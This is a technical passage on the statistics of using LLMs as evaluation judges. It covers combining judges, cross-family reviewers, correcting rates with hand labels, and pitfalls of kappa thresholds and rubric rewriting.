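Taking the lower of the two judges' scores, as Khan and colleagues did for circuit explanations, means a description passes only if both judges pass it. This protects against favouritism, because a judge that is generous to its own model family can't pass a description alone. It also rejects more good descriptions. If each judge wrongly fails 10% of good descriptions, independently of the others, then 19% fail with two judges and 41% fail when all five of five judges must pass them.

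When judges give scores, one that breaks down can also distort the average. If four judges give a description 4, 4, 3 and 4, and a fifth refuses the task and its reply is recorded as 0, the average falls from 3.75 to 3.0, while the median stays at 4. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove that a single faulty judge can badly bias an ordinary average, and that a robust average tolerates faults in up to half the panel. A robust average does not protect against an error that most of the judges share.

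Having people label the items on which the judges disagree is probably the best use of a small hand-labeling budget, provided that some of the budget goes to items on which the judges agree. In the running example, reviewing the 220 disputed descriptions leaves 70 mistakes among the other 780. Checking a random 100 of those 780 would find about nine mistakes, which would put the error rate among the 780 between about 4% and 16%. The check won't correct the remaining mistakes, but the team can use it to estimate how many there are.

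### Having one model review another

Instead of voting, a second model can review the first judge's reasoning and answer, then give the final answer. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reviewer should come from another family. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, and a model from another family reviewed its answer. For comparison, Qwen2.5-72B reviewed answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

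Each figure is the accuracy of the final answers to 200 questions.

| Reviewer | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Same family (Qwen) | 83.5% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
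| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

GPT-4o did better than the same-family reviewer on three of the four cues. But of the 20 results for reviewers from other families, only six were better than the same-family result, and 13 were worse than having no reviewer. The evidence for using a reviewer from another family was stronger when the models chose between two answers and the user had stated a preference. In that setting, all five reviewers from other families reached 45% to 53%, compared with 40.5% for the same-family pair.

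The comparison is also uneven, because the same-family pair started from a much weaker judge. A direct test would have had another Qwen model review Qwen2.5-72B, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

A model's own accuracy was a poor guide to how well it reviewed. On questions with a majority cue, Kimi was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone and 40.0% of the time when it reviewed Qwen's answers. Shared blind spots can't easily explain a result so far below what either model scored alone. When Wang and colleagues used half the questions to pick a reviewer for each cue, accuracy on the other half was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% for always using GPT-4o. This method required knowing which cue was present, but the results still support testing a reviewer on labelled examples before relying on it.

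A reviewer can also find more real errors while raising more false alarms. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong second model found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% when the original model did the review. On code, the second model found 40.0% of errors and the original model found 36.7%, but only 35.6% of the problems the second model reported were real, compared with 46.9% for the original model.

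A team that plans to report kappa should collect the second judge's labels before showing it the first judge's reasoning. Once the second judge has seen that reasoning, agreement between the two partly reflects the first judge's influence.

### Correcting a rate with hand labels

Hand labels can also correct an overall rate. The team uses them to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly positive items that it marks positive, and its specificity, the share of truly negative items that it marks negative. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

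true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 30% of 1,000 features as related to deception, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The estimated true share is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. It is so much lower than 30% because more than half of the marked features are false alarms. If 143 features are truly positive, the judge finds about 129 of them and wrongly marks a fifth of the other 857, or about 171, for a total of 300.

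The estimate is less precise than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If both come from a random sample of 200 hand-labelled features, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 23%. Their method can narrow this interval by including more hand-labelled items of the kind that adds more uncertainty, which here is the negatives.

The 200 hand labels alone would give an interval of about 9% to 19%, which is narrower than the corrected judge's interval. This is common. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found no judge accurate enough for its corrected rate to beat hand labels alone on the same labelling budget. Another method, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled rate and adjusts it only as far as the judge's labels have proved informative. In this example, it would narrow the margin of error from about 4.8 points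 to 4.2. Judges are still useful for labelling individual items, but they add little precision to a single overall rate unless they are very accurate.

The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ by generator. Suppose 70% of descriptions from each of two explainers match, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for the explainer from its own model family and 0.9 for the other. The judge passes 72% of the first explainer's descriptions and 66% of the second's, a false gap of 6 points. Correcting both with the average specificity of 0.8 gives 74.3% and 65.7%, which widens the gap to 8.6 points. Correcting each with its own specificity gives 70% for both.

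Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the correction divides by a measure of that ability, which magnifies any mismatch. Gemma also scored lower with a judge from its own family, so family bias wasn't the cause.

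The obvious remedy is to estimate error rates separately for each generator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the same approach when errors depend on a factor such as response length. It requires more hand labels, and it can't make up for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, separate rates gave an interval that ran from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

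Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with intervals, and weakening the claim if they differ between generators. A shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

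### Pass marks and rewritten rubrics

The kappa of 0.6 that researchers often treat as a pass mark has no more basis than Landis and Koch's arbitrary bands. Whether two judges reach it can depend on how common a label is.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) treated low agreement between judges as a warning. They tested whether probes could use a model's internal activity to predict whether its response would be unsafe. Three judges, Llama Guard, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 200 responses in each of five scenarios. If the average kappa between the judges fell below 0.6, the researchers flagged the scenario but left its result unchanged.

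They flagged only the scenario in which users pressed the model to agree with them, where the average kappa was 0.44. Qwen and Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.80, while Llama Guard's kappas with them were 0.24 and 0.28. Family doesn't explain the split, because Llama Guard and Llama 3.3 both come from Meta. It may matter more that Llama Guard is a specialised safety classifier and the other two are general models.

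The low average probably depends on a handful of responses. Li, Yang and colleagues describe 200 responses from this scenario, of which the panel labelled only two unsafe and disagreed on six. These figures and all three kappas would result if the general models flagged three and two responses, Llama Guard flagged five, and all three flagged only one response in common. In that case, every pair of judges gave the same label at least 97% of the time. The judges disagree about which responses are unsafe, but seven flagged responses are too few to show much about any judge.

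In another scenario, all three kappas were exactly 1.00. Li, Yang and colleagues call that result degenerate and do not count it as independent agreement. A strict kappa cutoff would have accepted this scenario and rejected one with too few unsafe responses to assess. It is better to flag scenarios and then look at the counts.

A low kappa is a more convincing sign that an annotator is unreliable when other evidence supports it. Awuni and colleagues dropped one of their three human annotators, whose kappa with the other two was between 0.14 and 0.18. This was below the minimum of 0.40 they had set in advance, and the annotator had also written no notes and given nearly the same confidence rating throughout.

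Teams may be tempted to rewrite the rubric until the judges reach the pass marks. Some rewriting is useful. For example, if Judge A passes descriptions that cover eight of ten texts and Judge B requires nine, stating the number removes a needless disagreement. But a team could also raise kappa by asking whether the description shares any word with any of the texts. The judges would agree on almost everything, but their answers would be poor evidence of whether the descriptions were right. A team can detect this by checking each new wording against hand labels, because the judges' agreement rises while their accuracy does not.

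Choosing the best of several wordings also raises the measured kappa by luck. With 100 descriptions, kappa has a standard error of about 0.08. If a team tries five wordings that all have a true kappa of 0.60, each on a different 100 descriptions, the best result will average about 0.69. The team should measure the chosen wording again on new descriptions and report that figure. Reese and colleagues used three of their 19 cases to find and reword criteria on which people agreed poorly, then calculated the reported kappas on the other 16.
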